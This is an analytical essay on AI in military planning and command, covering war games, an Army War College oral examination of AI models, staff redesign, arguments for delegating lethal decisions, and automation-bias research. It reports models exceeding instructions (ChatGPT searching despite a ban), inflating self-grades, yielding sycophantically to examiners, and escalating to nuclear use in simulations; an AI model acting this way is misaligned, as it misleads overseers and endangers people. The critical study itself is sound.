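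The captains kept AI out of developing courses of action and call this the most important finding of the rotation. It was a choice rather than a finding, because the plans officer never asked the software for a course of action, so nobody saw whether it would have produced a bad one. Their caution also conflicts less with DASH-3 than it might seem, because the DASH-3 tools started from a weapon already matched to its target, while the brigade's planners were deciding which part of the fight would be decisive, where to concentrate their forces and what the reserve would do.

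The Army War College had a worse experience with Donovan, a generative AI system made by Scale AI. Staff at the college's Center for Strategic Leadership used it in a week-long classified war game in late May 2025. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) reports three weaknesses. When someone asked for a movement time, Donovan predicted a likely answer from its data instead of calculating one. It could not reason reliably about geography, which made its movement tables even worse. It also could not recall earlier rounds of work unless users managed its memory.

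These weaknesses are serious in a planning tool. A convoy travelling 240 kilometres at 40 kilometres an hour needs six hours, plus the time the whole column takes to pass. This can be worked out on any calculator, but a system that guesses may give a different answer each time. Wilcox and Pfaff wrote in December 2025 that Donovan had not improved, because the experiment that paid for its licences could not fund further development.

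Wilcox and Metcalf describe another failure, from July 1, 2025. Army strategists on a training course had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan, and the lead facilitator noticed the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason about situations without precedent. That is a lot to infer from one exercise, and they describe their own evidence as anecdotal. The students missed Taiwan too, and models have plenty of writing about Taiwan to learn from.

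In another game that July, Donovan ran GPT-4o, an OpenAI model first released in 2024. AI has improved greatly since then. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) reports that faculty panels at the same college gave its oral examination to four newer models between February and March 2026, and all four passed. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged an A, and ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4.2 each averaged a B+. Six of the eight examiners rated the models average or better compared with graduating students, who are mostly senior officers. However, the examiners knew they were grading machines, and some models became repetitive as the sessions went on.

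The examination tests the ability to discuss strategy, so it did not repeat the calculations and map work that Donovan failed. Boyce and colleagues also say that it does not show the judgement planners need. DASH-3 is more relevant to Donovan's failures because its tools handled fuel, timing and routes. Those failures therefore seem to come from relying on a language model alone, which developers can fix by connecting the model to a calculator and mapping software. They do not show that AI in general is bad at planning. The wrong travel times at Fort Polk suggest that some of the tools staffs use still have the same problem.

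Better calculation would not remove every difficulty in campaign planning. *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (Denzel, 2026) describes work at U.S. Forces Japan, where planners used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet through the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled targeting and command software. They asked language models to define the command's roles, which include military readiness, alliance management and diplomacy. Each answer was coherent but made one role fit by playing down another. The planners eventually recommended that the commander keep three separate roles and accept that they did not fit together neatly.

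Denzel, a Marine Corps planner, found the failed answers useful because they took little effort to produce and each showed where the commander had to choose. He argues that software cannot discover which objective should come first, because the data doesn't contain the answer. A model can rank the objectives, but in his view the ranking becomes a priority only when someone with authority adopts it and accepts what the other objectives will lose. If he is right, a headquarters could give software nearly all its drafting and still need a person to set priorities, however good the models became.

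### The case for smaller staffs

Faster planning does not necessarily mean fewer planners. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page, advertises a 36 percent cut in planning time from Thunderforge, a project at the US commands for the Pacific and Europe. If the figure is right and the work divides neatly among people, a command could do the same planning with about a third fewer planners, or keep them all and produce about 56 percent more plans. It could also use the saved time to check and debate plans, as the brigade at Fort Polk tried to do.

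Benjamin Jensen, a political scientist and Army reserve officer, argues for headquarters with fewer people. In American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures*, he says that headquarters have grown as they have taken on information from air, space and cyberspace, and that each addition makes the rest harder to coordinate. Large headquarters are also easy to find and hit because they cover a lot of ground and give off radio signals. Russia lost so many in one part of Ukraine that the area became known as the "Graveyard of Command Posts." Jensen expects AI agents, software that pursues a goal through many steps by itself, to draft plans and update staff estimates. A smaller team could then spend its time on "what if" questions.

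*Rethink Napoleonic Staff* (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025), a study from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), proposes three designs for a staff that uses AI agents. A "networked" staff keeps today's sections, such as intelligence and logistics, but each has fewer people and its own AI agent. In a "relational" staff, teams of agents produce competing plans and the commander chooses between them. In an "adaptive" staff, a small group of people works with planning agents, while other agents update the plans as supplies, readiness and the enemy change.

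The study reports that the adaptive staff did best against a Chinese blockade, a missile campaign and a landing, and that smaller staffs produced more viable options faster. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did the evaluation. Experienced officers helped develop the designs in three workshops, but no real headquarters of each kind planned against the others. The models' preference is a reason to try the adaptive design, but only weak evidence that it would work. The study calls for years of experiments with competing staffs.

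CSIS says on its page for the study, *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, that a Pentagon AI office funded the work and that Strohmeyer works for Scale AI. The company would benefit if headquarters bought more agents. That does not make the argument wrong, but it is another reason to want an independent test. Scale AI concedes that experiments with AI in war games have produced "too little comparative evidence" to guide adoption across the force.

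Wilcox and Pfaff cite research showing that AI greatly reduced the number of people needed for targeting at a real headquarters, the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. They add that the Army has not yet changed its doctrine or its other fire support staffs to match. But targeting is probably easier to do with fewer people than campaign planning is, because it involves many repeated steps.

Wilcox and Metcalf object to redesigning staffs around agents. They argue that an agent carries out a series of tasks on its own, so it makes little sense to use one when the underlying model cannot do each task reliably. This was a strong argument against the 2025 version of Donovan, but it weakens as models and their tools improve. The case against smaller staffs should therefore not depend on it.

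Wilcox and Pfaff raise a more lasting objection, which follows from the doctrine that planning is often worth more than the plan. Five officers who have approved a machine's draft may know the plan less well than twenty who each worked through part of it. Jensen answers that the five would have more time to ask how the plan could fail. That seems plausible if commanders protect the time, but they may use it to demand more plans.

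Smaller staffs also have a problem when the network fails. Jensen and Strohmeyer say officers must be ready to take over if the enemy cuts their connections. But if 20 people with agents do the work of 60, those 20 will have to do it all by hand during an attack, when the work is most urgent. The captains at Fort Polk recommend rehearsing without AI for this reason, and an army could also keep agents running on local computers. Either precaution reduces the risk but takes resources, and keeping extra officers in reserve would use up part of the saving.

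The danger missiles pose to headquarters is perhaps Jensen's best argument, because it applies even if AI plans are no better than human ones. Still, an army can make its headquarters harder to hit by spreading the same people across several small sites. AI would help if it reduced how much staff at different sites had to communicate, but neither DASH nor the CSIS study measured whether it does.

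### A commander who always approves the top plan

Suppose software gives a commander a ranked list of plans every day, and the commander has approved the top one 100 times in a row. No law has changed, and the commander still has the legal authority to reject any plan. Subordinates carry out each plan because the commander ordered it, but the software may be choosing which plan that is.

The approvals alone cannot settle this, since a careful commander would also approve 100 plans if all of them were good. But if each top plan had a 97 percent chance of being viable, the best tool's rate in DASH-3, and the failures were independent, the chance that all 100 were viable would be less than 5 percent. The commander would then almost certainly have approved at least one plan that would not work. After only 20 approvals, the chance that all were viable would be about 54 percent, so one could infer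 little about the commander's attention from the record.

During training, a headquarters could test whether a commander is still choosing between plans by secretly moving a flawed one to the top of the software's list. A commander who rejects it is still exercising judgement, even after 100 approvals. If the commander approves whatever comes first, the software is choosing the plan and the commander's authority has become a formality in practice.

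It also matters who decided how the software ranks plans. If the commander told it to accept delays rather than lose aircraft, the commander made an important part of the decision in advance. Commanders already do something similar when they issue their intent or let a crew decide when to fire. If a company's engineers set those priorities and the commander does not know what they are, the commander who approves a plan is also approving the engineers' priorities. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, part of the US National Defense University, recommends building ethical and legal limits into a model's objectives and interface. That could prevent some bad decisions, but it would also give the designers more influence over other decisions.

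Even before AI, a general who always accepted the chief planner's recommendation would in effect have left the planner in charge. But the general could ask the planner to defend the plan, and the planner might admit doubts. Software can also produce reasons, but they may not reveal what determined its ranking of the plans.

A milder version of this happened at the Army War College on July 18, 2025. A team in a Pacific war game asked Donovan for a plan, and the plan it produced ignored limits on resources. About 30 minutes into the game, the players realised the plan could not work, but one of them still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game because of the delay. Denzel has seen the same habit outside war games, in staffs that treated coherent AI recommendations as a substitute for a decision. The question also applies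 to combat. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude through Maven in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran.

Deference to AI could also affect the staff. An essay on The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes a hypothetical AI agent that has trained beside a battlegroup commander for years. The commander has known the human intelligence officer for only a few weeks, and so trusts the agent over the officer when they disagree. If the commander is killed and a successor follows the agent by instinct, the essay argues, the agent is "de facto in command." The intelligence officer would still hold the post but would have lost most of its influence.

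## Whether better plans justify handing over command

A commander may drift into approving whatever software recommends. Some writers on defence go further and argue that armed forces should give AI authority deliberately, because it will decide better than people do. Their argument has three premises:

1. The better decision-maker should decide.
2. Tests can show that AI decides better than people.
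3. Nothing else about a human decision is worth more than the gain in quality.

If all three are true, keeping a person in charge leads to needless deaths or defeats. DASH-3 provides evidence only on whether AI decides better, and only for one part of battle management. People still apply it more broadly. An opinion article in Common Dreams described the experiment as a "targeting exercise," although the DASH-3 tools started from a target someone had already chosen.

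### The case for delegation

Frank Kendall, Secretary of the Air Force from 2021 to 2025, said at a Mitchell Institute discussion in July 2026 that the armed forces should "let the AI do it" once it is better than a person at deciding whom to kill and they are confident of that, Stassis reported for Military Times. Kendall said he could easily imagine AI being perfect on a rifle range where targets pop up and a soldier has to decide whether to shoot. AI is never tired or afraid. He also thought that many Americans would rather have a robot than a police officer pull them over, because a programmer can tell the robot never to shoot, or to shoot only if a particular thing happens.

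Kendall had flown in an AI-controlled F-16 as it manoeuvred against an experienced pilot in another aircraft. When the F-16 sank to its minimum altitude of 10,000 feet, the AI pulled it back up and resumed the manoeuvre. Kendall concluded that AI was already as good as the best pilots "at this at least."

His standard for delegation is that the machine must start out better than a person at their best. DASH-3 did not test that, because its human participants were deliberately put under stress and were working outside their training.

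In the last of three essays, Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, describe a "vast gulf" between saying that we should not let AI make lethal decisions and saying that AI cannot make them well (Hill and Gerras 2024). They argue that people who find the idea frightening tend to move from the moral claim to the technical one, and so avoid the question of whether better plans would justify handing over command. Someone who thinks it wrong for a machine to choose whom to kill can still admit that the machine might be very good at it.

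Hill and Gerras want to settle the technical claim by testing AI against human experts in complex simulated battles, where it would have to "be better than the best." They would accept that AI cannot meet this standard only after good-faith research had failed repeatedly, probably over decades and at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. This is a reasonable way to run a research programme, since giving up early would prove nothing, but it would be a poor rule for deciding what to use in war, where the people who want to hand over authority ought to prove their case first.

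War Room's *MEAT VERSUS MACHINES* bases its case against human intuition on psychology. Gary Klein found that experienced firefighters match a fire to ones they remember and quickly reach a workable plan. Paul Meehl found that even crude statistical methods equalled or beat the predictions of psychologists and other professionals. Daniel Kahneman explains both findings by arguing that intuition becomes reliable when the environment is predictable, the expert practises often, and feedback is prompt and clear. War seldom meets any of these conditions. A general may fight one major war in a career and never learn whether another plan would have worked better.

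This is a strong argument against generals relying on intuition, but the same conditions limit AI. A statistical formula needs many past cases with known outcomes, and wars are few and unlike one another. Hill and Gerras answer that AI can survive its mistakes and learn from them. It can do this in a simulator, but what it learns is only as reliable as the simulator. War on the Rocks' *AI's Inhuman Advantage* (2023) describes an AI pilot that beat an experienced human 15-0 in a dogfighting competition. It fired while the two aircraft flew head-on at each other, a shot that pilots are not allowed to take in training because they might collide. Whether this tactic would work in combat or lose too many aircraft depends on how often they would really collide.

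James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, bases his argument on speed. In Small Wars Journal's *Humanity’s Last Order* (2026), he imagines a war between two militaries with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs every cognitive task at least as well as people. A swarm of 10,000 drones has ten targets and loses 1,000 drones attacking the first. Software immediately reassigns some of the remaining 9,000, while thousands of other swarms adjust in the same way. Lacey argues that no human could follow such a battle, and he expects any side that pauses for human approval to lose. Commanders would therefore make their decisions beforehand, in a statement of intent that might run to tens of thousands of pages, and give no further orders once the AI had it.

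Lacey keeps the decision to start such a war in human hands, because false alarms have brought the world close to nuclear war before. The rest of his argument depends on AGI, or military AI close to it, which he considers inevitable, and on the statement of intent covering whatever happens. In his own example, software might respond to very heavy losses in the Taiwan Strait by abandoning operations there and looking for better opportunities elsewhere. A president would surely regard that as a political decision. Under Lacey's scheme, officers would have to decide before the war how many losses justify abandoning operations.

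### When a person and a machine decide together

Even if AI makes better decisions than a commander, the two can still decide together, and whether that improves on AI alone depends on how well the commander reviews its choices. Suppose AI chooses well in 90 cases out of 100, and a commander alone would choose well in 80. If the commander reviews the AI's choices, corrects five of its ten errors and wrongly overrules two of its good choices, the pair gets 93 right. If the commander corrects only one error and wrongly overrules five good choices, the pair gets 86 right, four fewer than the AI would have alone.

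Hill and Gerras (2024), in their second essay, expect human review to make things worse in intense combat. They argue that even if people have some talents machines lack, officers facing an endless queue of decisions will approve them in batches, defer to the software or change its settings without permission. Their argument is weaker for campaign plans, which a commander can consider for hours or days.

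A brilliant chief planner does not take command from a mediocre general, partly because subordinates need to know whose orders to follow. A defender of delegation can accept this, since a government could in principle give an AI authority by law. The AI's test scores would then be a reason to appoint it, as a good record is a reason to appoint a general.

Reviewing AI plans works only if the commander can recognise a bad one. Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, expect the most creative AI plans to look wrong to experienced officers. They cite Ulysses Grant's 1863 campaign in the American Civil War, when he left his supply lines and marched deep into enemy territory to attack Vicksburg from the rear. His subordinate William Sherman thought the plan reckless but carried it out, and Vicksburg fell. Similarly, in 2016 the program AlphaGo made a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that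 experts first took for a mistake.

Both stories are about choices that worked. Officers have also proposed many plans that looked reckless and were, and Sherman at least knew Grant. Hill and Blair suggest that a commander can trust a plan without understanding it if several independently developed AI systems reach the same answer, much as artillery units fire only when separate calculations agree. If two systems each err on 10 percent of problems and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 1 percent. If they were trained on the same material, both could make the same mistakes on nearly 10 percent.

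This problem may have appeared in the Army War College's oral examination of four AI models. When examiners let the models choose a regional command to discuss, all four chose Indo-Pacific Command. Boyce and colleagues think this probably reflects the volume of public writing about that region rather than independent judgement.

### War games and an oral examination

The DASH problems came with a commander's intent already written, so they could not show whether AI is good at strategy. The Army War College's war games and examination came closer to testing that.

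In the Pacific war game that Wilcox and Metcalf describe, the organisers at first discouraged the team from using Donovan, which ran GPT-4o, because of lessons from earlier experiments. As soon as the rules allowed, the team asked Donovan for a solution and received the plan that ignored resource limits. In the exercise about a Chinese cyberattack, Donovan's first recommendation was far more aggressive than the policy the students eventually chose. The scenario did not mention Taiwan, and both Donovan and the students overlooked it.

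Wilcox and Metcalf give no scores and no result for a team that planned without Donovan, so we cannot tell from the games whether people or AI decided better. The games do show that a 2025 system missed important things and that trained officers let the omissions stand. Small Wars Journal (2026) gives a more favorable account of a game at the Army's Command and General Staff College in November 2025, in which AI increased the output of novice planners and helped them apply doctrine more deeply. Novices probably have the most to gain from such help, so this is weak evidence about generals.

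The oral examination was a more systematic test. A student normally spends 90 minutes with faculty members who have not taught them. The panel picks three questions from a list of 12 that students have seen. The student answers each for five minutes and then takes unscripted questions for ten minutes. Examiners grade the use of course concepts, strategic thinking and communication. For the experiment, eight faculty members in three panels examined the four AI models by voice. Each session had two or three questions and no course materials, and some lasted only 15 minutes.

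Boyce and colleagues counted all four models as passing based on their combined grades, but a student needs at least a B in every category, and ChatGPT's lowest category score was a B-minus. They also call Claude's lead over the other three models statistically significant. But each model's 13 to 16 scores came from a small number of conversations, each of which produced several scores, so the evidence is weaker than 13 to 16 independent scores would provide.

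ChatGPT described an outdated process for buying weapons as current and searched the internet despite instructions not to. Gemini confused an Army concept with a joint one, and its answers got worse with each question. It graded its own work A, A and A-minus, while examiners gave it B, B and B-plus. Claude did much better. One examiner gave it an A-plus in all three categories and doubted that any student would ever be so comprehensive and organised.

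All four models tended to give way when examiners challenged them. When an examiner raised a planning error, Claude replied, "Of course. You're right." A good officer should concede a real error, but giving way to a bad objection would be much more worrying in a machine with authority, because a confident subordinate could talk it out of a sound plan. Examiners could test for this by raising some objections they knew to be false and seeing whether the model defended its plan.

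The examination counts for less than 10 percent of a student's final grade, and the Army can also judge students on their decades of service. An AI model has no comparable record. Hill and Gerras could fairly reply that few of the students have commanded a campaign either.

### The art of command and the science of control

US Army doctrine distinguishes the art of command from the science of control. The art of command is the creative and skilful use of authority through timely decisions and leadership, and it draws on intuition, experience, judgement and the ability to inspire people under extreme stress. The science of control consists of the systems and procedures that support the commander, such as staff processes and communications networks. Wilcox and Metcalf argue that AI can help with control but cannot take over the art of command. In a podcast for War Room (2026), they warned that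 AI could rush people into decisions that are tactically efficient but strategically disastrous.

The evidence does not fit the distinction between the art of command and the science of control. Donovan did worst with movement times, geography and memory, which belong to the science of control and are supposed to suit machines. The newer models did well at discussing strategy under questioning, which is closer to the art of command. Donovan's failures were also fixable, so they do not show a lasting limit.

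Wilcox and Metcalf also argue on theoretical grounds that generative AI reasons inductively, by predicting from past examples, while command requires abductive reasoning, which they define as the ability to draw inferences about problems without precedent. They cite the historian Lawrence Freedman, who studied command decisions since the Korean War and found no meaningful pattern in them. But if past decisions follow no pattern, a general's experience should not help much either, because it too consists of past examples.

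Donovan's omission of Taiwan may have a more ordinary explanation. In the oral examination, Gemini described Chinese activities in detail but avoided the word "China" until an examiner pressed it, while Claude and Grok named China readily. Boyce and colleagues suggest that ethical guidelines, limits in the data or companies' wish to sell their models worldwide could explain the avoidance. Whatever the cause, Claude and Grok did not share this fault, so it is not a limit of language models in general.

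Whether a machine could ever have strategic judgement is still an open question. An essay in Military Strategy Magazine warns that strategists tacitly assume machines can in principle replicate human thought, and that long-term plans for AI-enabled forces will suffer if they are wrong. Hill and Gerras criticise the opposite assumption, that human judgement will always be superior. M.L.R. Smith, a professor of strategic theory in Canberra, makes neither assumption in *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026). He defines strategy as working out how means can serve political ends when an opponent is also acting and much is uncertain. That definition does not require the strategist to be human, and Smith is more interested in what AI systems can do than in whether they really understand.

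Wilcox and Metcalf write that good commanders have an emotional bond with their troops and know their morale as well as their capabilities. This part of the art of command may outlast others. An AI might estimate morale accurately and write a good speech, but soldiers would still decide whether to risk their lives for an AI commander, and higher planning scores would not resolve that question. This limit would matter less in the war Lacey describes, because drones do not need a commander to inspire them.

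### Conflicting aims and theories about the enemy

Another objection is that, however good the models become, software can find the best plan only after someone has defined "best." Suppose plan A scores 9 out of 10 for military gain and 3 for keeping the support of allies, while plan B scores 6 and 8. If the two aims count equally, B wins by 7 to 6. If military gain makes up 80 percent of the total, A wins by 7.8 to 6.4. Software can calculate that the plans tie when military gain makes up 62.5 percent, but it cannot determine from the scores how much allied support should count.

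Denzel warns that AI makes it easy for planners to miss the choice of which purpose to put first. It readily produces tidy plans with evenly weighted objectives, and it will add detail for as long as planners ask. He thinks campaigns succeed when a commander deliberately puts one purpose first and accepts that others will suffer. A balanced plan lets the staff avoid arguing over priorities, and nobody has to admit to having made a choice.

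A campaign plan also depends on a theory of how force will change what an enemy does. A planner may expect that bombing power stations will turn the public against its government, which will then negotiate. But even if the bombs hit every power station, the public could rally behind the government instead. Denzel argues that nobody can prove such a theory in advance. At best it is plausible, given assumptions that may turn out to be false.

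Only one of these difficulties, the conflict between aims, clearly calls for a human decision. How an enemy will react is a very hard question of fact, but AI might become better than generals at answering it. Choosing between keeping an ally and winning sooner is a decision about what a country is willing to lose, and skill at forecasting does not give anyone a better claim to make it.

Lacey proposes, roughly, that the commander set the priorities and leave the rest to AI. But commanders often have to revise their priorities once events force a choice. Wilcox and Metcalf, drawing on Freedman, ask what happens when a unit's initiative in effect replaces the original goal with a new one, or needs resources from a neighboring unit. Somebody then has to decide whether the goal has changed, and an order written before the war may not cover the case.

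### AI-aided air power against Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026, with AI helping to find and rank targets. In Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran*, Schmitt calls the air campaign tactically impressive. But according to Small Wars Journal's summary, he argues that it failed to coerce Iran, whose decentralised leadership adapted quickly to the death of Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei. Further threats had little effect because the United States could only threaten more of what Iran had already survived. Iran kept the Strait of Hormuz closed. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that Iran only had to make Americans feel that victory was not worth it, even if Iran suffered more destruction.

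*In Iran, air power fails America once again* (Arquilla, 2026), written during the war, criticises Pentagon leaders for judging success by the rate of attacks and the share of targets hit. A thinking enemy, Arquilla writes, can disperse and disguise what it needs to keep fighting. He sees the air campaign in Iran as the latest in a line of failures that includes Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, where heavy bombing did not achieve what American leaders wanted.

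His history has exceptions, and he admits that bombing contributed to Serbia's withdrawal from Kosovo in 1999. Another essay in Military Strategy Magazine argues that air power may well be enough for a limited aim in Iran, such as setting back its nuclear and missile forces for some years. Whether the campaign failed therefore depends partly on its aim, though it did not make Iran's government submit.

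Better tactical plans add little when the theory behind a campaign is poor. Suppose a campaign succeeds only if the strikes work and the enemy then gives in, and that successful strikes have a 10 percent chance of making the enemy give in. Doubling the chance that the strikes work, from 45 to 90 percent, raises the campaign's chance of success from 4.5 to 9 percent.

People chose this strategy, however. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, blames the order on President Trump, goaded by analysts who promised a short air war. Arquilla's critique therefore counts at least as much against human judgement as against AI. Hill and Gerras could cite the war as a case of leaders trusting their instincts against the historical evidence. But the war gives no reason to think that AI would have chosen a better strategy, since the military was using AI to choose targets.

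AI may have influenced the strategy indirectly. Arquilla suggests that technologists persuaded Trump and the Pentagon that AI would finally make strategic bombing work. He offers this only as a plausible explanation, though he says Air Force generals and others in the Pentagon have told him they hope AI will solve the problem. If he is right, impressive tactical software led Trump and the Pentagon to overrate a poor strategy.

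Arquilla accepts that AI can be useful in battle. He praises Ukraine's drones, some of which complete an attack by themselves when jamming cuts the link to their operator. He also cites a 2019 war game at Fort Benning in which a small defending force with AI-managed reconnaissance beat a much larger attacker whose reconnaissance was under human control. Defenders usually have some advantage, so AI may not have been the only reason the smaller force won.

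Arquilla is much more worried about AI in strategic decisions. Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran 21 simulated crises with Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 games (95 percent) and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 16 (76 percent). Arquilla concludes that AI has no moral abhorrence of nuclear war. The scenarios or instructions could also have produced this escalation, and he gives no figures for people playing the same games. Even so, a government should not assume that a model that discusses strategy well will show restraint.

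### Choosing whom to kill

Some people would refuse to let a machine decide whom to kill even if it made fewer mistakes. Arquilla reads Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, published in May 2026, as a call to prevent lethal weapons that take people out of the loop. Wilcox and Metcalf object to separating violence from "human moral agency."

This objection is about what it means to kill someone, so error rates cannot answer it. A person who decides to kill can recognise the target as another human being, hesitate, and refuse an order that seems wrong. That person also has to live with the decision and can be held to account for it. As an essay in War on the Rocks points out, neither is true of an AI agent. On this view, when a machine kills a legitimate target, someone has died without any person judging that he should. Many people would similarly object to a court that convicted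 defendants by algorithm, even if it jailed fewer innocent people.

Supporters of AI reply that avoidable deaths matter more. If human crews would wrongly kill ten civilians in a series of strikes and AI would wrongly kill five, insisting on human judgement means five more civilians die. Those five gain nothing from a person having thought about them first. Human decisions in war are also often less thoughtful than critics assume, since a frightened soldier may fire before recognising anyone. A machine has no life to protect, so it can wait, which is a large part of the appeal of Kendall's robot police officer.

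Hill and Gerras add that an AI designed to account for risks to people might choose more compassionately than a person with an AI adviser. They cite research by Shane Schweitzer and others in which people judged job applicants to be less human after hearing that an algorithm, rather than a human analyst, had selected them. If officers see the people on an AI-generated target list the same way, keeping a person in the loop could weaken the sympathy it is meant to preserve. But judging a job applicant is very different from ordering a strike, so the comparison needs testing before anyone relies on it.

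A lower error rate saves lives only if the number of strikes stays about the same. People who make a fatal mistake in 10 percent of 100 strikes make ten, while an AI that makes one in 5 percent of 500 strikes makes 25. AI would also need explicit moral limits. Lacey expects it to pursue the commander's intent "ruthlessly," with no moral limits except those that people have written into it. Earlier war plans could leave many of these limits unstated because planners trusted human commanders to make moral decisions about lethal force.

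If AI would kill fewer innocent people, a government that refused to use it would find that choice hard to justify to the families of those who died. But this argument is strongest for identifying targets, because investigators can count mistakes afterwards. A commander also decides how many deaths an objective is worth, and no test can measure an error rate for that decision.

Arquilla would choose between human and AI control according to the use. He thinks everyone could agree that people should control weapons of mass destruction, and surely also strategic bombing of civilian infrastructure, while AI could defend computer networks against hackers and ships against drone swarms on its own. Kendall could accept the defensive uses because machines react faster than people. Someone who believes only a human may choose whom to kill could accept them too, since shooting down an unmanned drone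 kills nobody.

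## Automation bias and the loss of planning skill

Keeping a person in charge prevents mistakes only if that person notices bad plans and rejects them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence should prompt doubt. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the software gave no warning. For example, an officer may approve an infrared weapon on a cloudy day because the software recommended it, or skip the usual check that a tanker is available because the screen shows no alert.

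An officer can rely on a machine without automation bias. One who approves most plans from a tool with an excellent record may be using time sensibly. This reliance is justified if it roughly matches the tool's accuracy and the officer stops relying on the tool when there is evidence against a plan.

Confirmation bias starts from a person's own belief. A planner who expects an attack from the north gives too much weight to any report that supports that belief. Automation bias could make the same planner abandon a well-founded belief because software predicts an attack from the south. If the software also predicts an attack from the north, both biases favour the same conclusion and an observer can hardly tell them apart.

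People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, when they reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is better than their own judgement. In 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

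In 2003, two accidents involving the American Patriot air-defence system killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes them partly to faults in how the system tracked and identified aircraft, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. A soldier who follows such a practice may not be biased. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior people who wrote the procedures.

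### How checking lapses

Suppose a battle manager reviews plans from a tool that is right 97 percent of the time, the rate of the best tool in DASH-3. On average, only one plan in 33 is bad. A manager who checks every plan thoroughly will find nothing wrong with nearly all of them, and each sound plan makes the next check seem less worthwhile. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A better tool produces fewer bad plans, but people may catch a smaller share of them.

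The bad plans also look much like the good ones, as the subtle faults in DASH-2 showed. Kane and Chaudhry warn that people may defer too much to language models because the models write articulate recommendations with precise coordinates and ranked targets. A coordinate with six decimal places looks carefully measured even if it wasn't. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

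A plausible error in an intelligence report can go unnoticed until forces are already moving, as one did in the spring of 2026. Lillis and Cohen (2026) wrote in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the report circulated across the US military during the war with Iran and said a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Keating (2026) wrote in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that an analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo, and that the military was preparing to board the ship. Aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the mistake.

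Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now studies wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad analysts had always failed to question where their data came from. With AI, she said, "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment." Keating thinks the incident looks like a textbook case of automation bias, though he notes that nobody has explained publicly how the analyst used AI. If the analyst had no evidence against the software's answer, the failure was poor checking or bad data rather than automation bias in the strict sense.

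Time pressure makes thorough checking harder. In two minutes a reviewer can see that a plan includes a tanker, but probably cannot work out whether the tanker carries enough fuel and will arrive in time. To judge the plan independently, the reviewer would have to look up the weather and the enemy's defences, calculate the timings, and form some idea of what a good plan would be. This would repeat much of the drafting work that the software was supposed to save. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify. Plans that combine ships, satellites and jammers are very hard to verify for someone trained mainly in air operations, as most DASH-3 participants were.

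### Experiments with aircraft and mammograms

Aviation researchers were the first to describe automation bias. In 1996 the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka called it a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing," meaning that people take the machine's answer as a shortcut instead of looking for information themselves. Three years later, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick had volunteers do a simulated flight task with or without an automated aid. When the aid failed to report an event, people using it were more likely to miss the event than people working without it. Some also followed the aid's wrong instructions when their reliable instruments contradicted them.

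Horowitz and Kahn ran a much larger experiment with a military task. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by a few visible features. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly visible aircraft. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice that supposedly came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

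People with the least AI background had an estimated 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The estimate peaked at 25 percent for people with some background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject become overconfident. The pattern fits their theory, but the figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Few people were at the top of the AI background scale, and only 25 in the sample answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

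Participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect practice scores. Participants also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the comparison group did so in 9 percent. These trials include many in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the comparison group, after adjusting for age, sex,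 AI background and practice scores.

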